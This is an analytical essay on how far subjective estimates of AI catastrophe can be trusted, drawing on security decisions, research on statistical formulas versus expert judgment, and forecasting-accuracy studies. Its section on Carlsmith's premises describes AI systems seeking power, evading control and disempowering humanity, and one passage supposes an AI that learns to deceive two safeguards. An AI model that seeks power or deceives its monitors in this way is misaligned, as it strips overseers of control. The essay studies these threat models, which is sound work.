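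Some writers reject such odds altogether. A December 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, published amid renewed fears that the war might turn nuclear, stated that the likelihood of escalation "cannot be estimated". That may well be right if it means that nobody could defend an estimate of 50% over one of 30%. But officials in October 2022 had good reason to think nuclear use was more likely than it had been in May, and they needed that judgment to decide how much effort to put into preventing it.

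### Kennedy's remembered odds

The most famous odds given by a president are also the least reliable. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and ordered a naval blockade. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev eventually agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in the 1965 book *Kennedy* that the president later put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war at between one in three and even.

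Kennedy's figure is weak evidence of what he believed during the crisis. He gave it afterwards, when he knew how the crisis had ended, and Sorensen published it after Kennedy's death. It also refers to war, which might not have become nuclear, though people often cite it as his estimate of the risk of nuclear war. And the remark doesn't show that Kennedy had any number in mind when he chose a blockade over an air strike, so it can't support the claim that governments use explicit odds to make such decisions.

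The peaceful outcome does not show that Kennedy was too pessimistic, since by his own figures peace was at least as likely as war. According to the National Security Desk, Washington did not learn until a 1992 conference in Havana that the Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba during the crisis. Those weapons would have made an invasion more dangerous than Kennedy had reason to think.

The Cuban crisis resembles an AI catastrophe more than the other two cases do, because the stakes were enormous and there were no records of similar crises from which to calculate a frequency. But of the three, only the bin Laden decision involved a well-documented debate in which advisers gave a president different probability estimates.

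### How good are officials' estimates?

Friedman's study *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* provides better evidence of how well officials judge odds than a few famous decisions can. It covers 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners, who took surveys at four advanced military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each survey asked them to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about current facts, so Friedman could score the answers immediately. About 2,500 judgments were forecasts, which he scored later.

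Only about 57% of the statements that officials considered 90% likely were true, while 32% of those they considered 10% likely were true. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were much better calibrated. About 85% of the events they considered 95% likely happened, whereas 62% of the statements officials considered 95% likely were true.

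The average official's Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to everything would have earned a better score, 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but they were so overconfident that it did not help their scores.

The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances of the reverse. Across 280 pairs of opposite statements like these, the two average answers added up to 110%, although the total should not have exceeded 100%.

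Using words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference to the officials' overconfidence. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Their forecasts were even more overconfident than their judgments of fact, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

In the two-minute training, officials read about earlier participants' overconfidence. Those whom Friedman randomly assigned to the training had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained group still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

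These were quick, intuitive answers to a survey. Analysts who spent months studying one compound may have made much better judgments about it, and Friedman presents the results only as a measure of intuition. Even so, the results make Obama's fifty-fifty estimate look more reasonable. Friedman now advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60% than to 90%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. Obama made roughly that correction when he heard 95%, 80% and 60% and ended up at 55%, though he may have had other reasons.

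Both sides of the AI dispute can use the study. Defenders can cite it as evidence that avoiding numbers does not cure overconfidence, and that numbers make overconfidence easy to measure and reduce. But it also weakens their argument from precedent. If the people who advise governments are this badly calibrated, the use of subjective odds by governments shows that the practice is common, not that the odds are accurate. Officials also learned of their overconfidence from questions with known answers, and nobody can supply such answers for AI extinction.

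The study also suggests a simple check on AI catastrophe estimates. Researchers usually ask people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which prompts them to imagine one. They could also ask a second group how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without one, then check whether the two answers add up to more than 100%. Even a small tendency to agree with the question could make a large difference to an estimate of a few percent.

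### How close is the analogy with AI?

Governments already act on subjective odds for one-off events, and Friedman is right that they cannot avoid judging what is likely. The argument from national security therefore works against anyone who says they should never do so. But Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to AI extinction estimates, and the security cases differ from AI in ways that support their objection.

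Obama's advisers were estimating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house, and they had a courier's trail to go on. Officials in 2022 were forecasting a decision that Russia's government might make within weeks, and they could listen to Russian officers discuss it. In both cases the evidence bore directly on the question. Researchers have evidence about how current AI systems behave, but using it to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 requires a long chain of assumptions about future technology and how people will respond to it.

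The short horizon also meant that new evidence could quickly correct a bad estimate, which it can't do for a probability about 2100. If an informant had seen bin Laden, for example, Morell's 60% would have been out of date within weeks.

Responsibility was also clearer. Obama could question the people behind each number, knew which of them had orders to be sceptical, and would have had to answer for a failed raid. The people who publish AI catastrophe estimates mostly address the public, and no single official has to weigh their numbers and answer for the result. A government could copy part of Obama's arrangement by asking named advisers for their odds, their evidence and what would change their minds.

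Critics can cite Bush's restraint over Syria as a precedent. Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but Bush refused to bomb it because the evidence was thin and his policy required an imminent threat. Friedman and Zeckhauser think such a refusal can be ethically justified, since many people believe that a government should not impose serious harm without concrete evidence, however likely it thinks the danger is. Critics can make the same argument against a law that would shut down AI companies because of a subjective 3% risk estimate. The argument is much weaker against measures that harm nobody, such as the contingency planning that Sullivan's team began when the chance of a nuclear strike was thought to be about 1 in 20.

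## Statistical rules against expert judgment

For 70 years, psychologists have compared simple formulas with people who combine evidence in their heads, as President Obama did when he heard several estimates of whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The formulas usually do at least as well. Some defenders of AI catastrophe estimates infer from this that a rough number worked out openly from its parts is better than an expert's general impression.

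### Meehl's question

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same information. He had in mind questions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or an applicant will do well at law school. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the conditions for the comparison: the question has only a few possible answers, the information can go into a table, and performance is judged on average over many cases. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

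In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board and scored prisoners by giving them one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared his rule with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 cases. When the rule predicted that a man would keep out of trouble, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted that he would not, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule made a prediction for everyone.

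Later researchers pooled many comparisons of statistical formulas with expert judgment. In the 136 covered by Grove and colleagues (2000), the formula was clearly more accurate in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) studied predictions by mental health practitioners. In their most rigorous sample of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the practitioner, and formulas were about 13% more accurate overall.

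In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report that statistical rules have an average advantage over expert judgment of 0.12 standard deviations across medicine, psychology, forensics and finance, which they call small but consistent. In medicine, some of the difference may reflect diagnostic thresholds rather than accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* suggests that doctors and rules differ mainly in how much evidence they require before diagnosing a disease. A doctor who would rather order ten needless tests than miss one heart attack will make more errors than a rule with a stricter threshold, but may serve patients better.

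Recht thinks comparisons between formulas and experts favour formulas almost by definition. Suppose 30 of every 100 prisoners with a certain record reoffend. Someone who knows only that record can do no better than to give each prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending, for a Brier score of 0.21. A psychiatrist who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, based on hunches unrelated to who reoffends, gets a worse 0.25. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction is the frequency in each group, and the obvious way to find it is to count past cases.

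Recht's argument explains why experts who know nothing beyond the record can't be more accurate than a statistical rule, but not why they are less accurate. A psychiatrist who said 30% every time would have matched the rule. The argument also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Recht notes that statistical rules often lose accuracy within a few years as the population changes, and that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, the expert and the rule are equally unable to predict them.

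### Why crude formulas do well

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula can beat human judges even if nobody has worked out how much weight to give each piece of information. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, took several prediction tasks and built 10,000 formulas for each, with weights drawn at random. They fixed only the direction in which each piece of information counted, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every piece of information the same weight.

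The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation. The last column shows the results for weights that the researchers fitted to one set of cases and tested on another.

| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
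| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges in the two rows on student grades were graduate students, so those rows are weak evidence about experts. But the judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists, and those in the last were a university admissions committee. Fitted weights did best only in the first row, where there were 861 patients to learn from. With small samples, fitted weights partly reflect chance, and Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 cases for each cue before preferring them to equal weights.

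A small example shows why the weights matter so little. Three people apply to a graduate school, which scores their tests, grades and letters relative to the average applicant. Suppose that equal weights are correct. A formula with random weights multiplies test scores by 0.3, grades by 1.2 and letters by 0.7. An expert knows the correct weights but marks Maria down by 0.6 just after reading an outstanding file, and marks Tom up by 0.6 after reading a very weak one.

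| Applicant | Tests | Grades | Letters | Equal weights | Random weights | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tom | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Lucy | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.55 | −1.5 |

The random formula puts the applicants in the right order even though its weights are badly wrong, while the expert, who has the right weights, wrongly puts Tom first. Other random weights could also reverse Maria and Tom, but formulas that agree on the direction of each cue tend to give similar answers. For example, if two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double will still correlate at 0.80.

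Consistency also explains why a formula that imitates an expert can beat the expert. Researchers record an expert's judgments on many cases, find the weights that best reproduce them, and use those weights instead of the person. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analyze such studies with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

Accuracy = *G* × *E* × *S* + *C* × √(1 − *S*²) × √(1 − *E*²)

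*E* is how well the cues can predict the outcome, *G* is how closely the judge's weights match the best ones, and *S* is how consistently the judge applies them. *C* measures anything useful the judge notices that a simple weighted sum leaves out. If *E* is 0.6, *G* is 0.9, *S* is 0.7 and *C* is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38. A formula with the same weights applies them with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

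The gain is usually smaller than in this example. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 39 tasks from medicine, business, education and psychology. The imitation beat the judge in 28, tied in one and did worse in ten, and most of the improvements were below 0.1. Reducing random variation in people's forecasts also seems to have helped the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues report that it accounted for more than half of the benefit from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together.

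### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people can notice things a formula leaves out. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the table. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's equation, knowledge like this raises *C*. The judge in the example above would need a *C* of about 0.28 to match the formula.

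People sometimes have knowledge that a statistical model lacks. Mellers and colleagues describe a study of catalogue sales in which the average of managers' forecasts and a statistical model's was more accurate than either alone. In another study, forecasters predicted the results of clinical trials, and a method that combined their estimates with trial data did better than a purely statistical one.

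But experts can also see too many broken-leg exceptions to a statistical rule. Meehl's answer was to record how often a clinician who says "this one is different" turns out to be right, and to check that record when the clinician says it again.

People who think AI is unusually dangerous are making a broken-leg claim. They accept that past technologies did not wipe out humanity, but argue that AI is different because it could act on goals of its own. They may well be right, and the record of past technologies is no more decisive than Professor Glotz's record of Fridays. But a broken leg is easy to see and its effect on walking is well understood, while people who study AI disagree about what its special features will lead to. There is also no measure of how often warnings that a new technology might end humanity are right, beyond the fact that no technology has done so thus far.

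### What the inference to AI requires

Defenders can put the argument from this research in four steps:

1. When experts and explicit formulas have the same information, the formulas nearly always predict at least as well.
2. Even crude formulas do so, because they combine the information in the same way every time.
3. People who judge AI risk without a structured estimate are relying on a general impression.
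4. A structured estimate of AI catastrophe should therefore be more accurate than an impression.

The argument needs cues that people know to be relevant, and many past outcomes against which to check them. AI researchers can suggest plausible cues, such as how capable a system is, whether it makes long-term plans and whether it deceives people in tests. They have no set of past AI catastrophes and near-catastrophes to show how much these cues matter. (Simple extrapolation beat individual forecasters on the XPT questions that have resolved, but there it had past trends to extend.)

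Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues think it is hard to apply Meehl's findings even to ordinary world politics. An analyst can't observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war the way a psychiatrist can consult data on thousands of patients. The few earlier wars that might serve as a reference class differ from one another more than patients with the same illness do.

Dawes partly solves this problem for defenders, because he recommended equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome. For example, a graduate school might want to know which applicants will have fulfilling careers, but it could not find out for 20 years and could hardly define "fulfilling". It can still add up test scores, grades and letters, since all three probably help predict the outcome. A government could do the same with warning signs in AI systems.

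Adding up standardized scores would give the government a ranking. It can suggest that one AI system is more dangerous than another, but not whether the danger is 0.01% or 10%. Turning a score into a probability requires knowing how often cases with that score ended badly. Dawes's correlations show only that equal weights put people in roughly the right order, which was enough for a school with a fixed number of places but is not enough to defend a risk estimate of 3%.

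But the lack of past outcomes doesn't make unaided impressions any better. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made this point in 1952 against doctors who objected to statistics because every patient is unique. He replied that if this were a reason not to count past patients, it would also be a reason not to learn from them. Critics who reject a structured estimate of AI risk because there is too little data can't rely on their own sense that the risk is small either.

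### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known structured estimate of AI risk comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.
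2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss counts as an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

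Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise in his report, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates. The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each running total below is the product of the estimates up to that point, starting from the top.

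| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters' median | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

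The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. They disagreed with him most over whether people would regain control after serious damage had begun, although nearly all of them could have been mistaken, on their final answers alone, for sceptics who doubted that powerful AI would arrive. Carlsmith also considered the sixth premise partly a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill carries little authority. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise their total from 0.2% to 0.5%.

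Breaking up the question made the dispute easier to understand but did not settle it. Carlsmith's view changed little after he read the superforecasters' reviews, because few of their arguments persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions.

He had warned that his own estimate was unstable, and by May 2022, a year after publishing it, he had raised it from 5% to more than 10%. Changing the probabilities of the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% is enough to double the total, though none of them moves by more than 12 percentage points. Few people could say with confidence which set of numbers is better.

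### How multiplication can mislead

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster is consistent, because the median of the forecasters' products need not equal the product of their medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, a second gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

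Some forecasters may have committed what critics of long chains of premises call the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a person gives each step a moderate probability and ends up with a tiny combined probability without ever having judged the overall outcome to be that unlikely. If each of six steps should get 90%, the combined probability is 53%. Someone who lowers every step to 70%, because 90% sounds too sure, will get 12%.

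Multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. If the second fails in 60% of the cases where the first does, because the same AI system has learned to deceive both, they fail together 6% of the time. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already evaded control and done $1 trillion of damage. Someone who pictures today's weaker systems will give too low a number. But so much damage might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the probability.

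A chain also leaves out every other route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says his covers one kind of worry among many. If the route it covers has a 5% chance and three others have an independent 2% chance each, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98³, or about 11%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares considered Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He has also objected to treating catastrophe as something that requires many things to go wrong, since it might happen unless many things go right.

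Listing the requirements for safety can also distort the estimate. Suppose humanity is safe only if researchers find a way to control advanced AI, every leading company uses it, and governments stop anyone who refuses. Giving each step 80% puts the chance of safety at 51% and the risk at 49%. Someone reluctant to go as high as 95% on each step will overestimate the risk, and the list may omit other routes to safety. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to break up a claim can hide how many things it requires. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both directions, toward catastrophe and toward safety. This is a sensible check, but it can't show which version gives the right number.

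### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Newer models apply the same idea to harms that happen more often. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed at the research organization SaferAI. Its users choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick indicators, such as an AI model's score on a hacking test, ask experts how each part would change with those indicators, and combine the results. For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

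Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 30 groups, eight attempts, 6% and $12 million, the expected damage rises to about $173 million. These modest increases more than quadruple the total, and similarly modest errors in the four figures could do the same. If each figure is typically wrong by a factor of two, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of four if the errors are independent and 16 if they all go in the same direction.

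SaferAI's experts therefore give both a best guess and a range for each part. A computer draws a value from each range, combines the values, and repeats this many times to show how far the total could vary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, builds its estimates of harm without AI as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of one event can depend on others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends such networks for harms with several interacting causes, but warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure.

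Murray and colleagues seem too optimistic in believing that their method can support overall claims with high confidence. Drawing thousands of values shows what the experts' ranges imply, but not whether those ranges are right. Murray and colleagues themselves say that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models properly.

Murray and colleagues are still better placed than Carlsmith to check their estimates, because cyberattacks happen every year. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers will know that something is wrong with it. They hope to extend the method to loss of control over AI, but have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. A good record on cyberattacks would show that the experts can judge attackers and software, but would provide little evidence about Carlsmith's fifth premise.

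### Does breaking up a question improve accuracy?

Dawes argued that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. His clearest support was a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The pathologists rated several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were useless for predicting how long patients lived, but a formula that used the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict it.

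Einhorn's result supports breaking up a question less strongly than it appears to, because his formula took its weights from the patients' actual survival times. Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures for the same study show that a formula imitating the pathologists' own weighting did no better than the pathologists. The separate ratings contained useful information, but extracting it required known outcomes. Carlsmith and the superforecasters had no such outcomes to use when combining their premises.

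Researchers could test the method on questions that resolve soon. They could ask one group of forecasters directly for next year's damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, ask another group for the component estimates, and score both. The superforecasters' two answers about 2070, 0.2% and 1%, can't serve as such a test because nobody yet knows which was closer.

The research that began with Meehl gives very little support to the numbers in AI catastrophe estimates. Its formulas gained their reputation from predictions about thousands of patients, students and prisoners whose outcomes researchers could look up. The research better supports splitting an estimate into a chain of explicit premises, since people combine evidence inconsistently and a chain lets others find the step they reject. A reader who sees Carlsmith's six premises, and not just his 5% estimate, can ask why he and the superforecasters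 differ by a factor of eight on whether humanity would recover control.

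## Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to AI catastrophe

Readers who cannot tell whether Carlsmith or the superforecasters reasoned better about AI may compare their forecasting records instead. Superforecasters have given accurate probabilities on many questions that later resolved. If that accuracy comes from general habits, such as starting from a reference class and revising their numbers as news arrives, the same habits should help them with AI. Their AI catastrophe estimates would then deserve more trust than those of people without a record.

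The Good Judgment Project is good evidence that some people consistently forecast better than others. But applying their skill to AI catastrophe requires three further assumptions. People who are good at forecasting elections must also be good at forecasting AI, and people who are good at forecasting next year must also be good at forecasting 2100. Either of these could be true without the other. Skill on common events must also extend to very rare ones, though forecasting scores hardly measure skill on rare events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, warns that superforecasting ability in one domain "does not necessarily transfer to other domains".

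### How the XPT's short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts participants made in 2022. The questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Forecasters did badly on questions about AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

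| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On a typical one of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome about 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes had a common cause, since language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, so the questions are closer to a single test than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the four ratios would multiply to 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

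Both groups instead expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. A forecaster who generally expected technology to advance quickly would have done better on AI but worse on climate. The experts' better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

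Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

This is fairly good evidence that skill transfers across subjects. Superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting politics and economics, and they matched specialists on technology and weapons. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, and even the median forecast did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly.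 Neither rule is useful for AI extinction, because predicting no change gives a probability of zero and there is no trend to extend.

### Why the missing correlation matters

The correlations FRI found between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct test so far of whether a good record makes an AI catastrophe estimate more credible. A reader who listens only to the most accurate participants has no reason to expect a higher or lower estimate than from the whole group. If the most accurate quarter had put AI extinction at 0.1% and the least accurate quarter at 5%, a reader would have had some reason to prefer the lower figure.

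Given this result, people who think the risk from AI is tiny cannot dismiss the AI experts' 3% estimate as the work of poor forecasters, nor can those who think the risk is large claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

Failing to find a correlation between forecasting skill and extinction estimates does not prove that skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only a third of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting skill and the rest is luck. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √(1/3), or about 0.17. With 110 participants, roughly the number who stayed to the end, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, so a study of that size would miss the relationship more often than not.

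Nearly everyone in the comparison was good at forecasting, which could hide an effect of skill. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but because professional players are all tall, a researcher who studied only them might conclude that it hardly matters. Adding people as inaccurate as the public sample would make a better test. A correlation can also miss a real effect if less accurate people make larger errors that cancel out, some guessing far too high and others far too low.

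A positive result could also have come from one belief about AI rather than from general skill. Someone who expected rapid AI progress in 2022 would have scored well on the benchmark questions and might also have given a high extinction estimate. That belief would still be relevant to the risk.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 questions will test accuracy over about eight years, only a tenth of the way to 2100.

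### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Most old long-range forecasts don't help much in judging whether forecasting skill lasts over decades, because they didn't include probabilities. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise by 55% to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Whether the forecast was a success depends on how large an error the forecasters allowed for.

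Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored a rare set of long-range forecasts that included probabilities. Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders, including secessions. Some participants were experts who had worked or published on the subject in question, and the others were highly educated generalists.

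The table gives average Brier scores. The "Known frequency" rule assigns every case a probability equal to the frequency with which such changes later occurred, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

| Subject | Years ahead | No change | Known frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
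| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These scores are evidence against the view that all forecasts beyond five years are worthless. Looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, spending about a minute on each country. But the result depends heavily on three countries, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea did so.

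Experts on borders did no better than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why borders move. If so, knowledge helps over long periods when it includes lasting principles of cause and effect. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has such principles for AI risk. The border forecasts also lost much of their advantage over predicting the known frequency, with about a third less error at 5 years but only about an eighth less at 25.

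To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions about slow changes that happened in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They concede that they posed easy questions about a placid period. They also projected the trend in the scores further into the future. Nuclear experts would still do better than a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while border forecasters would fall to that level after a little more than 50 years. This is a low standard, since someone who predicted that no border would change in 25 years would also have beaten it, with a score of 0.23.

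The 1997 participants also answered a question that is more like AI catastrophe, whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the experts on nuclear proliferation gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts scored better, as anybody with lower numbers would have. A single nuclear strike in that time would have reversed the ranking. For the century to 2097, the experts gave 40% and the others 42%, so knowing which group had the better record is of little help in estimating the risk over that period.

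### Accuracy by horizon on Metaculus

Forecasting sites have scores for many more questions, though over much shorter periods. The table shows average Brier scores for the Metaculus community at different times before a question resolved, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before resolution | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
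| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | none |

Accuracy seems to improve slightly between one year and three, but a longer horizon surely doesn't make forecasting easier. Each row covers a different set of questions, and the 57 that had been open for three years may have been easier. A fair test would follow the same questions from start to finish.

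A year ahead, the Metaculus community's forecasts on AI questions were no better than a constant 50%. But thirteen questions are too few to show much, and the site's weighted forecast, which favours people with better records, had a respectable Brier score of 0.107 on them. In a later analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus disputed the charge that its performance was "near chance". It reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions and better results on questions with numerical answers. A calibrated forecaster who answered 70% to everything would score 0.21, so the yes-or-no forecasts contained some information, but not much.

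Some people have used short-run tournaments to estimate how fast accuracy declines over longer horizons. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* extrapolates from the Good Judgment Project and finds its results compatible with a "fairly slow" decline for superforecasters, but acknowledges that nobody can know. One reader replied that the question has no general answer, because some things, such as whether the Sun will exist in ten years, are easy to forecast and others, such as how a particular coin will land, are impossible. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* also reaches only limited conclusions and calls for more and better data.

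### Forecasts of AI milestones

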